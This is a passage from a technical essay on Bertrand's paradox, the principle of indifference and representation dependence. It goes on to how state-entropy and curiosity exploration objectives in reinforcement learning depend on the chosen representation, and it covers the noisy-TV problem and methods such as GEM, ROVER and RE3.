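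Drory's objection seems to me decisive against the claim that symmetry alone gives a unique answer. We can write "the position of the circle doesn't matter" as an equation only after specifying what stays fixed while the circle moves, and that depends on the procedure for choosing the chord.

Jaynes describes a problem from the mathematician Richard von Mises that cannot be solved in this way. A mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If the proportion of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3, because a mixture with three-quarters wine has a ratio of 1/3. Jaynes suggests that such a problem leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all the invariances it implies.

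### Saying how the chord is chosen

Most of the writers whom Jaynes quotes on the paradox hold that the question has no definite answer until someone says what "at random" means. On this view, straws, darts and spinners are three different problems, each with its own correct answer. Louis Marinoff worked this view out in detail in 1994 and distinguished seven versions of the question.

Van Fraassen objects that this gives up the principle, which was meant to turn an incomplete description into definite probabilities. If the description must first specify which quantity is uniform, the principle adds nothing. As Shackel notes, Marinoff could reply that giving a chosen quantity a uniform distribution is itself an application of the principle. But the hard part was choosing the quantity, and whoever described the problem has already done that.

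Shackel adds that not knowing how the chord was chosen only makes a person more ignorant, and the principle was supposed to handle ignorance. Such a person could treat all the ways of choosing as equally probable and average the resulting answers. But there are infinitely many probability distributions over the chords, so averaging requires a measure on the set of distributions. Many measures are available and they give different averages, so the same paradox arises in choosing a measure.

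Shackel argues that Jaynes's symmetry argument changes the question by treating a chord in one circle as part of a long line that also forms chords in neighbouring circles. This is true of straws, but Bertrand asked only about a chord of a circle. Shackel concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle of indifference in its general form, at least for anyone who keeps the usual rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many separate events.

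Some parts of Shackel's case are weaker than others. He rejects the answer 1/4 because choosing midpoints uniformly by area gives the diameters a probability of zero. But they also have probability zero if angles or distances are chosen uniformly, so this argument would exclude all three answers. He also concedes that his dispute with Marinoff is finely balanced if Bertrand's question has no meaning beyond its specific versions. His conclusion still holds despite both points, because even on Marinoff's view the principle of indifference does not determine which quantity should be uniform.

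Later work has mostly confirmed the dependence on description but disagreed about how much it matters. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, consider probability spaces whose uniform measure comes from a group of symmetries. They read the paradox as a proof that relabelling the events in such spaces need not preserve their probabilities. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, examine the proposal to replace indifference with a rule of adopting the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the counterpart, for beliefs, of a coverage objective. They find that this rule handles the chords no better and leads to a further paradox. In a 2024 book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel offers a solution in which a more general principle about knowledge limits when indifference applies.

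### What full independence would cost

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller prove that a rule that gives the same answer in every description lets us conclude very little. They study procedures that start from a set of statements about probabilities, keep some or all of the probability distributions that fit those statements, and accept whatever is true of every distribution kept. For example, logical entailment keeps every distribution that fits, while maximum entropy keeps only those with the highest entropy.

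Their first example is an object about which nobody knows anything. If the only available word is "colorful", there are two possibilities, and maximum entropy gives "colorful" a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the vocabulary consists of "red", "blue" and "green", each of which may be true or false, and "colorful" means that at least one is true. Seven of the eight combinations count as colorful, so the probability is 7/8. If an object can have at most one of the three colors, only four combinations remain and the same rule gives 3/4.

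Halpern and Koller call a procedure robust if adding certain statements doesn't change its conclusions about the original subject. These statements link the original vocabulary to a new one, as the definition of "colorful" does, and imply nothing new about the original subject. Robustness therefore covers both changes of representation and the addition of irrelevant information. Halpern and Koller's main result is a proof that every robust procedure is "essentially entailment". If the procedure concludes that a probability lies strictly between two bounds, the original statements already implied that it lies between them or equals one of them. For the unknown object, a robust procedure can conclude at most that the probability of "colorful" is more than 0 and less than 1.

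A weaker requirement is that the answers stay the same under every translation that preserves the logical relations between events. Halpern and Koller call this representation independence, and prove that it has the same consequence when the starting statements are all certainties. When some statements are about probabilities, the known exceptions are not useful. One turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise yields only what the statements entail. Halpern and Koller claimed in an earlier version of the paper that a milder condition about irrelevance would rule out these exceptions, but withdrew the claim after Manfred Jaeger found a counterexample. They also prove that no representation-independent procedure can treat unrelated propositions as independent by default.

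Suppose that, with no information, a procedure gives "colorful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Translating "colorful" as "red" gives "red" the probability α, and the same goes for "blue" and "green". Translating it as "red, blue or green" also gives that combination the probability α. But if an object can have at most one color, the combination must have probability 3α, which is a contradiction.

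Halpern and Koller compromise by deciding in advance which translations are reasonable. They would accept replacing "colorful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". Their procedure starts with a set of prior distributions for each vocabulary. Given a new statement, the procedure replaces each prior with whichever distribution fitting the statement is closest to that prior in relative entropy. They prove that a translation leaves the answers unchanged exactly when the priors in the two vocabularies match under it.

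The choice of priors therefore involves a trade-off between drawing definite conclusions and keeping them unchanged under translation. A set that contains every prior except those that assign certainties gives the same answers under all translations, but allows almost no conclusions. A single uniform prior gives definite numbers, and these stay the same under a translation that splits every possibility into the same number of parts. This is why putting a picture screen in all four rooms left the best policy unchanged, but putting screens in only two changed it. Halpern and Koller also construct an intermediate case that treats separate groups of propositions as independent. Its answers stay the same under any translation that rewrites each group in its own terms.

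### A rover on a circular field

The chord and cube problems are about belief, but the same structure appears in how an agent divides its time between places. Suppose a designer wants a rover to cover a flat circular field evenly, and the field has a radius of 100 metres. A "radius rover" spends equal time in each metre of distance from the centre, while an "area rover" spends equal time on each square metre. Neither favours any compass direction.

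The radius rover spends half its time within 50 metres of the centre. The area rover spends a quarter of its time there, since the inner circle has a quarter of the area. These fractions match two of Bertrand's answers because a chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint lies within half the radius of the centre. His other answer, 1/3, would fit a rover in a hemispherical crater that spreads its time evenly over distance along the ground from the bottom. Seen from above, that rover spends a third of its time within half the radius of the centre.

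The two rovers differ greatly near the centre. The innermost ten metres contain 1% of the field's area and the outermost ten contain 19%, but the radius rover spends a tenth of its time in each. On average, it therefore spends 19 times as long on a square metre in the inner band as on one in the outer band.

The radius rover has the highest possible entropy when the log records positions as distance and bearing, and the area rover has it when the log records east and north coordinates. Both ways of recording positions are common.

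| | Time within 50 m | Entropy below the maximum, distance and bearing | Entropy below the maximum, east and north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius rover | 1/2 | 0 | 0.44 bits |
| Area rover | 1/4 | 0.28 bits | 0 |

By the change-of-variables formula, the gaps are the same as for speed and energy, because area grows with the square of the radius.

### Belief and design

The principle of indifference is about what to believe, whereas a coverage objective is an instruction. If two people have the same information and assign probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 to the same event, that the chord is longer, at least one of them is wrong. A designer who asks for equal time per metre of radius doesn't contradict one who asks for equal time per square metre, because neither is making a claim about what is true and each can get a rover that does what they want.

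This removes the paradox for anyone who is setting a goal. Van Fraassen's objection also loses its force, because specifying the goal was always the designer's job, and a designer who names the quantity that should be uniform has not given up a principle. One can still criticize the choice as unsuited to its purpose. For example, a designer who wants the rover to mow the field should choose area.

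The paradox returns if the designer justifies the goal by ignorance. Suppose the rover must find a lost beacon, and the designer says that nobody knows where it is, so the rover should search everywhere equally. This applies the principle of indifference to the beacon, but the principle doesn't determine which of the two rovers searches equally in the right sense. To choose between them, the designer needs to know how the beacon got there. If it fell from an aircraft whose crew ignored the field's boundary, equal areas are about equally likely to contain it. If someone walked from the centre in a random direction and dropped it after a random distance of up to 100 metres, rings of equal width are about equally likely to contain it. The usual argument for coverage as preparation for unknown tasks has the same problem whenever it assumes a uniform belief about the tasks.

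The problem also returns when people treat the score as a fact about the agent, for example by saying that one rover explores more thoroughly than another or has more options. Such a claim should not depend on the equipment that recorded the visits. Halpern and Koller raise a similar worry about belief. They imagine two agents with different sensors that have not yet made any observations, and find it unreasonable that the two should reach different conclusions about the distance to a tree. In the case of coverage, suppose an engineer replaces the radius rover's range-and-bearing sensor with a satellite receiver that reports east and north. If the rover drives exactly as before, its score falls from the maximum to 0.44 bits below it. The lower score is wrong as a description of the rover, because its exploration has not changed.

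The radius rover spends half its time within 50 metres of the centre, whichever sensor records it, but whether this counts as even coverage depends on the sensor.

No formula can avoid this problem by ignoring labels altogether. Any policy that leaves no gaps in the field is uniform in coordinates built from its own cumulative distribution. A score that is the same under every relabelling must therefore give all such policies, including those of both rovers, the same value, so it cannot rank them. Halpern and Koller's theorems are about inference and do not directly cover visits, but full independence from representation has much the same drawback in both cases.

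Averaging the score over many representations doesn't help either, because someone would have to decide how much weight each representation gets. Shackel makes the same objection to averaging over ways to choose a chord. An average over ten logs in different units of distance and one in units of area would differ from an average over one of each.

A claim that names its reference measure, such as "this rover spreads its time more evenly over the ground area", is true or false regardless of the coordinates used. It supports a broader claim about exploration only if there is a reason to care about area, and restricted invariance can sometimes provide one. If the field is just a circle drawn on a plain, a good score should not change when the map's origin moves, its axes turn or its units change from metres to feet. Entropy relative to area passes this test, while a measure that counts distance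 from the centre fails when the centre moves. Drory's darts are the closer model here because a rover occupies points rather than lines. But if the centre holds the rover's only charging station, moving the centre changes the rover's situation, so this argument for area no longer applies.

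## Similarity functions and distances inside the entropy

Area is a natural reference measure for a flat field, but there is no equally natural one for camera images or for the 29 numbers that describe Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. It is often easier to say how far apart two states are than to choose a reference measure. Shannon's formula doesn't use these distances, since it treats any two distinct states as completely different.

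*Exploration by Running Away from the Past* (Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can matter for Ant. Its method rewards an agent for visiting states that differ from those its earlier policies visited. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that difference, Ant can collect reward just by moving its joints into new positions, without finding new ways to move around. The paper therefore also proposes a version based on distance, measured as the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. A neural network computes the reward, and a constraint in its training keeps the rewards of successive states within about 1 of each other. The reward for a new leg position two steps from a familiar one can therefore be at most about 2 higher, while the reward for a place a hundred steps away can be up to about 100 higher.

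### Distances between recorded states

Distance can also enter through the estimate of the entropy. Let Rᵢ be the distance from the i-th of N recorded states to its j-th nearest neighbour, for a fixed j. For states with n coordinates, the estimate that Mutti and colleagues use simplifies to

Ĥ = (n/N) Σ ln Rᵢ + C,

where C depends only on N, n and j. The recorded states affect the score only through the distances Rᵢ, so a designer who changes the distance changes the reward, even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

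Suppose a robot logs speeds of 10%, 20% and 30% of its maximum in one run, and 80%, 90% and 100% in another. If the distance is the difference in speed, every logged speed is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour and the two runs score the same. If the distance is the difference in kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed, the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.05 in the slow run and 0.17, 0.17 and 0.19 in the fast one, so the fast run scores 1.6 nats more.

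Mutti and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between state vectors. Pratticò and colleagues point out that a hand-specified distance like this is hard to extend to images. People usually measure the distance between image embeddings instead, which makes the encoder part of the reward. The formula also fails in a grid, where an agent often returns to the same cell, because Rᵢ can then be zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

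### Entropy with a similarity function

Ecologists have a closely related problem. A meadow with ten species of grass is less diverse than one with ten very different kinds of plant, but the two have the same Shannon entropy if their species occur in the same proportions. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold proposed diversity measures that include the similarity between species, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (identical). *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) suggests measuring similarity as the fraction of traits that both species have or both lack. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) gives another possibility, the proportion of evolutionary time that passed before the two species diverged. It also remarks that dividing a community into species may be somewhat artificial, but that including similarities makes this matter less.

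Gallego, Vani and colleagues (2019), in *GAIT*, introduced the idea to machine learning under the name of geometry-aware information theory. Let p(x) be the share of time in state x and k(x, x′) the similarity of two states. The typicality of x is its average similarity to a randomly chosen visit,

p_k(x) = Σ p(x′) k(x, x′),

and the similarity-sensitive entropy is

H_k(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p_k(x) = −E[ln E k(x, x′)],

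where the inner average is over x′ and the outer one over x. If distinct states have similarity 0, the typicality of x is just p(x) and H_k is Shannon's entropy. For continuous states, integrals replace the sums, and repeated visits cause no difficulty.

Raising e to the power of H_k gives an effective number of states, which *Spread* (2012) describes as between 1 and the length of the list. If an agent divides its time equally between two states of similarity s, the effective number is 2/(1 + s). This is 2 if the states have nothing in common, 1.33 if s is one half, and 1 if the states are identical.

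Coarse-graining is a special case. *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference* (Miller, 2026) proves that H_k equals the Shannon entropy of the groups if similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. This solves the problem of the robot in the building where the two right-hand rooms have screens with random pictures. If k is 1 for two log entries from the same room and 0 otherwise, the robot's score is the entropy of its position, although the log still lists every picture separately.

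Miller also proves that relabelling states one-to-one leaves the entropy unchanged if each pair of states keeps its similarity. A robot can therefore log either speed or energy without affecting H_k, provided the engineer fixes the similarity of each pair of speeds in advance. If the engineer instead recomputes the similarities from differences in the logged numbers, the entropy changes. When a relabelling merges states, Miller gives two merged groups the highest similarity between any of their members, which guarantees that merging cannot raise the entropy. For example, if similarity halves with each step along a row of three states, merging the first two produces a state whose similarity to the third is one half, not one quarter.

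### Two near-duplicates

A three-state example shows how partial similarity affects the best policy. States A and B have similarity s to each other, and state C has similarity 0 to both. Shannon entropy is highest when the agent spends a third of its time in each state, however similar A and B are.

The calculation is easiest with the order-2 version of the entropy,

H_k,2(p) = −ln Σ Σ p(x) p(x′) k(x, x′).

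The double sum is the average similarity of two independently chosen visits, so the agent should make it as small as possible. Let w be the share of time in A and B together. For a given w, an even split between the two is best, and the average similarity is then

w²(1 + s)/2 + (1 − w)².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = 2/(3 + s), and the effective number of states is (3 + s)/(1 + s).

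| Similarity of A and B | Best share for A and B together | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

As A and B become more alike, the best policy changes smoothly from treating them as two states to treating them as one, but a list of states can only count them as two or as one. Counting options raises the same difficulty, since two nearly identical options hardly give a person twice as much choice as one.

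The result doesn't depend on using order 2. Gallego and colleagues quote a theorem of Leinster and Meckes that a single distribution maximizes the entropy of every order, so 2/(3 + s) also maximizes H_k. At this distribution, all visited states have the same typicality. In Gallego and colleagues' own three-point example, the two similar points receive 0.273 each and the third receives 0.454.

Equal typicality also gives the best policy for the building with the screens when pictures in the same room are only partly similar. If eight equally frequent pictures have similarity s to one another, the robot should spend 8/(9 + 7s) of its time on the right. This fraction is 8/9 for s = 0 (the same as with plain Shannon entropy), 64% for s = 0.5 and half for s = 1. A designer who considers the pictures less relevant can set s higher, which removes more of the distortion.

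### How close counts as similar

Designers rarely have a table of similarities, so they usually start from a distance d(x, x′) and convert it to a similarity k = e^(−d). States at distance zero then have similarity 1, and distant states have similarity close to 0. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) uses the more general form e^(−ud), where u is a free scaling factor. A large u makes even close neighbours count as different, while a small u makes almost all states count as the same.

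The scaling factor can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one robot divides its time equally between two posts 10 metres apart, and another divides its time equally among the corners of a triangle with sides of 1 metre. With k = e^(−d) and distances in metres, the first robot has an entropy of 1 bit and the second has only 0.79 bits, because its three corners are close enough together to be fairly similar. With distances in feet and the same formula, the first robot still has 1 bit, but the second has 1.48. Changing units doesn't affect the ranking by differential entropy, but it can here because the definition of similarity depends on the unit. A designer who switches to feet must therefore adjust u to match.

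### Geometric Entropy Maximisation

Guo, Azar and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Entropic Exploration*, train agents to maximize H_k. They call their method Geometric Entropy Maximisation (GEM). The obvious approach has a practical difficulty, because H_k contains the logarithm of an average over all visits, and inserting the average of a small sample gives a biased estimate. Guo and colleagues therefore train an additional function g and maximize

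E[ln g(x)] − E[k(x, x′) g(x)] + 1

over both g and the policy, where x and x′ are independently chosen visits. For a fixed policy, the best value of g at x is the one that maximizes ln g − g p_k(x), which is 1/p_k(x). With this g, the first term equals H_k and the other two cancel, so the policy that maximizes the whole expression also maximizes H_k.

At each step, the agent receives the reward

ln g(x) − k(x, x′)(g(x) + g(x′)),

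where x′ is a randomly chosen visit from the same policy. Since g is large for states of low typicality, the first term rewards the agent for reaching unusual states. The second imposes a penalty if x resembles the other visit.

So far k has been fixed. Guo and colleagues would like to learn it from data, and they examine what happens when training adjusts k only to raise the objective. With a finite set of states, the objective is highest when k is 1 for identical states and 0 for all others, which gives Shannon entropy again.

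For continuous states, they ran a small experiment without an agent. They drew numbers between 0 and 30 from a density with two peaks, 30% around 7.5 and 70% around 22.5, and trained g to recover the density. With the fixed similarity e^(−2|x − x′|), the learned density was close to the true one. When they instead used k = e^(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖), where f is a neural network trained to raise the same objective, the learned density was uniform.

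The data were the same in both cases. The network had learned to stretch the crowded parts of the range and compress the sparse ones until the numbers were evenly spread. Ordinary training had produced much the same coordinates as a cumulative distribution does.

When states are continuous, a coverage objective that is free to choose its own representation therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. If f can stretch distances without limit, the score can grow without limit for every policy whose visits have a density. If f must keep its outputs within a fixed range, every policy that leaves no gaps along a single coordinate can reach the same maximum score. The objective can still distinguish policies on a finite list of states, but only because someone fixed the list beforehand.

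Guo and colleagues also show the failure in a trained agent. The agent had to find a goal in a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and its input was a picture of the grid. In a noisy version, one square of the picture changed at every step to a random choice from 65,536 colours. With f trained only on the entropy objective, the agent did no better in this version than one that moved at random. The colours varied far more than the agent's position, so f could spread out the colours while representing the position poorly. The failure came from the learned f, because the square was always in view and the noise alone would not have changed the best policy.

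The repair is to add a term that keeps successive states close together:

−Σ (δ^q + ‖f(x_t) − f(x_{t+1})‖^q)^(1/q).

Guo and colleagues call this adjacency regularisation and use q = 4, with a positive constant δ. The term penalises large distances between successive embeddings, while the entropy objective pushes the embeddings of unrelated visits apart. The distance between two embeddings then roughly follows the number of steps between the states. Encoding the random colour incurs a large penalty because the colour changes abruptly at every step, whereas the agent's position changes by at most one cell. With this term, the agent learned the task as well in the presence of the noise as in its absence.

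Guo and colleagues also compared GEM with other exploration methods, adding the task reward to each method's exploration reward. GEM learned two gridworld tasks faster than the other practical methods and was comparable to them on two standard control problems. It also learned as fast as an idealized agent whose exploration reward came from exact counts of visits to each cell. These results suggest that step-based similarity is useful for finding goals in such environments, but someone must still set the scale of the similarity.

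The constant δ and the weight of the adjacency term determine this scale. Guo and colleagues compared three scales in the two rooms, keeping the formula the same. At the finest scale, the agent visited the cells of each room almost evenly. At the medium scale, it spent more time near the walls, because the cells in the middle counted as nearly the same while opposite walls still counted as different. At the coarsest scale, the embeddings formed a line, and the agent had no incentive to leave a single path through the rooms. The entropy of the visits to actual cells was higher at finer scales.

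### ROVER

Pratticò and colleagues avoid the collapse by training the representation on a different objective. Their method, ROVER, minimizes the average similarity of two visits, the same quantity as in the near-duplicates example:

J(d) = Σ Σ d(x) d(y) k(x, y), with k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩.

Here d is the visitation distribution, φ(x) is the embedding of state x, and the brackets denote the inner product. J is the squared length of the average embedding. This average is about as long as the individual embeddings if the agent stays among states with similar embeddings, and shorter if the embeddings point in different directions.

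The logarithm of 1/J is the similarity-sensitive version of the Rényi entropy of order 2. Gallego and colleagues conjectured that H_k is concave for a broad class of similarity functions, meaning that a mixture of two distributions never has less entropy than the average of their entropies, but Miller reports a counterexample. J has the mathematical advantage that, when k is an inner product, the J of a mixture is never higher than the average of the separate values.

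Pratticò and colleagues state the link to diversity for nonnegative, normalized similarities, which normally means that each state has similarity 1 to itself. Their implementation scales each embedding so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, which doesn't guarantee a self-similarity of 1. The vector (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with itself, but (½, ½) has only ½, so an agent that never left a state with the second embedding would have an effective number of two states. In principle, an agent can therefore lower J by choosing states whose embeddings are spread over many entries, as well as by visiting a wider variety of states.

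Pratticò and colleagues train φ on a prediction task. A linear model predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the action, and it is trained to match the true next state better than other states in the batch. This training does not use the coverage score, so φ cannot learn to raise the score simply by stretching the embeddings. φ still depends indirectly on the policy, because the policy collects the data.

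ROVER also needs a model of what happens in states the agent has not visited. An ordinary estimate would predict an embedding close to zero there, which would make J small and make unvisited states look like excellent coverage. Pratticò and colleagues therefore have the model assign all such predictions to an artificial "sink" state, so that everything unknown in effect counts as one state. A parameter ε sets the penalty for time in the sink. Small values made little difference with plenty of data, but ε = 10 prevented effective exploration.

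In a series of small mazes with 3 to 7 connected rooms, ROVER needed between 2,800 and 10,800 steps before its policy visited at least 95% of the cells within 20 runs. This is 63 to 74 steps per cell, so the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the maze. In two mazes, with either cell labels or images as input, ROVER visited every cell in substantially fewer steps than the other methods. When used to collect new data, its finished policy covered each maze in about a tenth as many steps as exploring from scratch.

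Pratticò and colleagues also used the data from each exploration method to train new agents without further access to the maze. The table gives these agents' average scores in a five-room maze. Agents lose one point per step, and a score of −300 means the agent never reached the goal. CQL is a cautious algorithm designed for fixed data, with safeguards that DDPG lacks. Contrastive Intrinsic Control, the strongest competitor, learns a collection of distinguishable behaviours.

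| Learning algorithm | Source of the data | Goal in room 4 | Goal in room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | ROVER | −21 | −26 |
| CQL | Contrastive Intrinsic Control | −21 | −300 |
| DDPG | ROVER | −140.6 | −221.7 |
| DDPG | Contrastive Intrinsic Control | −100.7 | −143.4 |

With CQL, only ROVER's data produced an agent that reached the farthest room. With DDPG, Contrastive Intrinsic Control did better on both distant goals, although these averages are each uncertain by about 140 points. Pratticò and colleagues explain the difference by how the two methods distributed their visits. Contrastive Intrinsic Control collected more even data, while ROVER returned more often to the start and the passages leading away from it. CQL benefits from well-travelled routes to the goal, while DDPG benefits from even data. So more even data were not always more useful, even in a maze where everyone agrees on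 the list of cells.

ROVER aims to cover its representations evenly, rather than cells. In the mazes, Pratticò and colleagues could check coverage by counting cells, and the learned similarity evidently worked well by that measure. They studied only simple environments with a few discrete actions, and leave for future work which representations would make coverage meaningful in high-dimensional settings.

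## Pixels, random encoders and learned image embeddings

A robot that explores a building through a camera has to measure its coverage from images, because it has no list of cells to check off. The simplest distance between two images is the square root of the sum of squared brightness differences over all pixels.

All pixels count equally in this sum, so a faint change across the whole picture can outweigh a strong change in a small part of it. In an 84 by 84 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, a dimming lamp that darkens every pixel by 0.1 produces a distance of √(7056 × 0.01) = 8.4. If the robot picks up a white key that covered nine pixels of a black floor, the distance is √9 = 3. A robot rewarded for pixel distance therefore gains more from the lamp, even if the key opens half the building and the lamp has no effect on what the robot can do.

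Pixel distance also barely reflects how far objects move. Sliding the key by three pixels, its own width, changes eighteen pixels and gives a distance of 4.2, and so does sliding it by fifty pixels.

Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations*, call image space "a poor metric for measuring similarity". They add that exploration cannot work directly on images because no algorithm could go through every possible image. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, illustrate the problem with a simulated robot in front of a background that changes colour at random. Searching for an image's nearest neighbours by pixel distance returned only images with similar background colours. Searching with several random neural networks together instead returned images with similar joint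 positions and different backgrounds.

### What each encoder makes count as different

RE3, the method of Seo and colleagues, encodes images with a convolutional network whose random weights stay fixed. In their robot experiments, the network turns three consecutive images into a vector of 50 numbers, and the agent's reward grows with the distance from this vector to its third-nearest neighbour among the vectors in memory.

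A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it responds to local patterns such as edges. Any improvement over pixels must come from this structure and the network's nonlinear steps, because a purely linear random projection would roughly preserve pixel distances and their faults. The random weights determine which differences the network picks up, and nothing in the method gives the key more weight than the lamp.

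In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) train the encoder of their method, APT (Active Pre-Training), by contrastive learning. They draw a batch of images from the agent's memory and make two copies of each, altered by small random shifts and colour changes. The encoder learns to place the two copies of one image close together and copies of different images far apart. The designer chooses alterations they consider irrelevant, so small shifts and colour changes should have little effect on the embedding. Anything else that helps to tell the images in a batch apart can have a large effect, including a random picture on a screen.

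The alterations used in contrastive learning have to suit the data. Seo and colleagues tried contrastive learning in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent receives a coded map of the seven-by-seven cells in front of it. It worked poorly, which they attribute to using alterations that come from work on images. A slight shift that would leave the scene in a photograph unchanged can move an object such as a key to a different cell in this map.

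Proto-RL, by Yarats and colleagues, trains the encoder together with 512 prototypes, vectors that serve as cluster centres. The network must predict from each image how strongly the next image will belong to each cluster, so consecutive images tend to get similar embeddings. A further constraint assigns every prototype an equal share of each batch.

Entropy measured over such clusters would be close to the maximum for almost any policy, as it would be over bins that each hold an equal number of the policy's own samples. Proto-RL avoids this by using the clusters only to choose points of comparison. It keeps four embeddings per cluster, 2,048 in all, and rewards the agent for the distance between a new embedding and its near neighbours among them. This gives rarely visited regions fairly stable comparison points, whereas a random sample of the agent's memory might miss those regions.

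An encoder can also learn from the agent's actions. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), a network uses the embeddings of two consecutive observations to predict the action taken between them. These inverse-dynamics features keep information that helps predict the action and can drop the rest, which may include important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

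### Random against trained encoders

Seo and colleagues tested their random encoder on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They found the nearest neighbours of several images, first by the distance between random embeddings and then by the distance between the simulator's true states. The two searches returned similar poses. The evidence is a few example pictures, so it does not establish how often the two distances would agree over thousands of states.

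Seo and colleagues' pre-training experiment is more informative. They trained Hopper agents for 500,000 steps without any task reward, then estimated the entropy of the true states from distances between the robot's joint readings. Over three runs, agents with the random encoder reached a higher entropy than agents with contrastive or inverse-dynamics encoders. The random-encoder agents also learned faster when later given the tasks of hopping and standing. The joint readings are a hand-picked representation, but none of the encoders had access to them.

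In another set of experiments, Seo and colleagues gave agents a task reward from the start and added the exploration reward to it. They kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the encoder behind the exploration reward. Agents learned faster with the random encoder than with contrastive or inverse-dynamics encoders, or with a network previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On a running task with a sparse reward, the algorithm reached an average score of 601.6 with RE3 and failed without it. On Hopper, inverse-dynamics features also required about twice as much computation as random ones.

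Seo and colleagues attribute the random encoder's performance to the stability of a fixed encoder, but stability can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet network was also fixed and did worse. They suggest it did worse because photographs look too different from the simulator's images.

Liu and Abbeel found the opposite ranking on 26 Atari games. Their agents explored for 250 million steps without reward, then trained for 100,000 steps with each game's score as the reward. On a scale where random play is 0 and an expert human is 100, APT reached a median of 47.5 and a mean of 69.6. With a fixed random encoder, the median fell to 33.2 and the mean to 41.1.

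Seo and colleagues also tested six Atari games and found that the random encoder outperformed the contrastive one, so the choice of Atari does not explain the conflict. However, they tuned the two encoders unequally. They tried exploration reward weights of up to 0.01 with the random encoder, and used 0.01 in two of the games, but tried weights of only up to 0.001 with the contrastive encoder.

The experiments also use the encoder differently. On the robot tasks, Seo and colleagues gave the exploration reward a separate encoder, so changing it affected only the reward. If APT's policy shared its encoder with the reward, freezing the encoder would also have handicapped the policy, and part of the drop in score would be unrelated to coverage. APT's much longer pre-training may also have given its encoder time to stabilize. These results therefore do not show that either kind of distance is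 better for coverage in general. Seo and colleagues say they do not claim that learned representations are unnecessary.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) compared encoders on more games but with a different reward. Their agents predict the embedding of the next observation and receive the squared prediction error as their reward. This curiosity reward differs from an entropy reward because a state stops being rewarding once the agent can predict it, however rarely the agent has visited it.

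"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared raw pixels, random features, inverse-dynamics features and the features of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short code and approximately reconstruct them from it. On eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., pixels did badly throughout. The autoencoder's features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable.

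Burda and colleagues then ran the random and inverse-dynamics features on 48 Atari games. Curious agents scored more points than random play in 70% of the games with random features and in 75% with inverse-dynamics features. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48. Chance could easily produce that margin.

Random features and inverse-dynamics features differed more clearly when agents moved to new levels of Super Mario Bros. After an agent had trained on the first level, both kinds helped it explore another daytime level, but only inverse-dynamics features helped it on a level with night-time colours. This suggests that the random features depended too much on colour.

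These results are measured in game points, which the agents did not receive in training and which do not necessarily rise with coverage. In a few games, such as *Atlantis*, curious agents did worse than random play. Another kind of reward provides some evidence that pixels work poorly. Liu and Abbeel pre-trained an agent for five million steps with a bonus based on visit counts and found no advantage over starting from scratch. They suspect that estimating how common an image is, pixel by pixel, is too difficult.

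### Screens that keep changing

Burda and colleagues also built a maze to test the noisy-television thought experiment about curiosity. The maze has nine rooms, and the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the room farthest from its start. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while one with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time.

They then added a television and an action that switches it to a random channel. The next picture is unpredictable, so the prediction error stays high and the agent can keep collecting reward by changing channels. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

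Inverse-dynamics features should ignore some kinds of noise, but not necessarily the television, because the agent's own action changes the channel. A new picture helps to identify which action the agent took, so training favors features that retain the picture.

Entropy rewards have a similar weakness. If the encoder preserves the pictures, new pictures lie far from old ones in the embedding space, and the agent earns reward for seeing them. Guo and colleagues found much the same with a randomly coloured square.

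A random screen can keep the agent in place more strongly under prediction error than under state entropy. Burda and colleagues explain that, with a perfect model, the expected prediction-error reward for a step is the entropy of what comes next. Without a task reward, the best policy is therefore to stay at the most random screen forever. Under exact state entropy, the best policy still visits the other rooms, though in the four-room building it spends 8/9 of the time with the screens.

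### When observation entropy is a good stand-in

RE3, APT and Proto-RL all maximize the entropy of something that the agent computes from its observations. Whether this also raises the entropy of the true states depends on how the states produce the observations. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, study this question for finite lists of states and observations. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only observations.)

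Let S be the state and X the observation. The grouping identity gives two ways to calculate the entropy of the pair, and equating them gives

H(S) = H(X) − H(X | S) + H(S | X).

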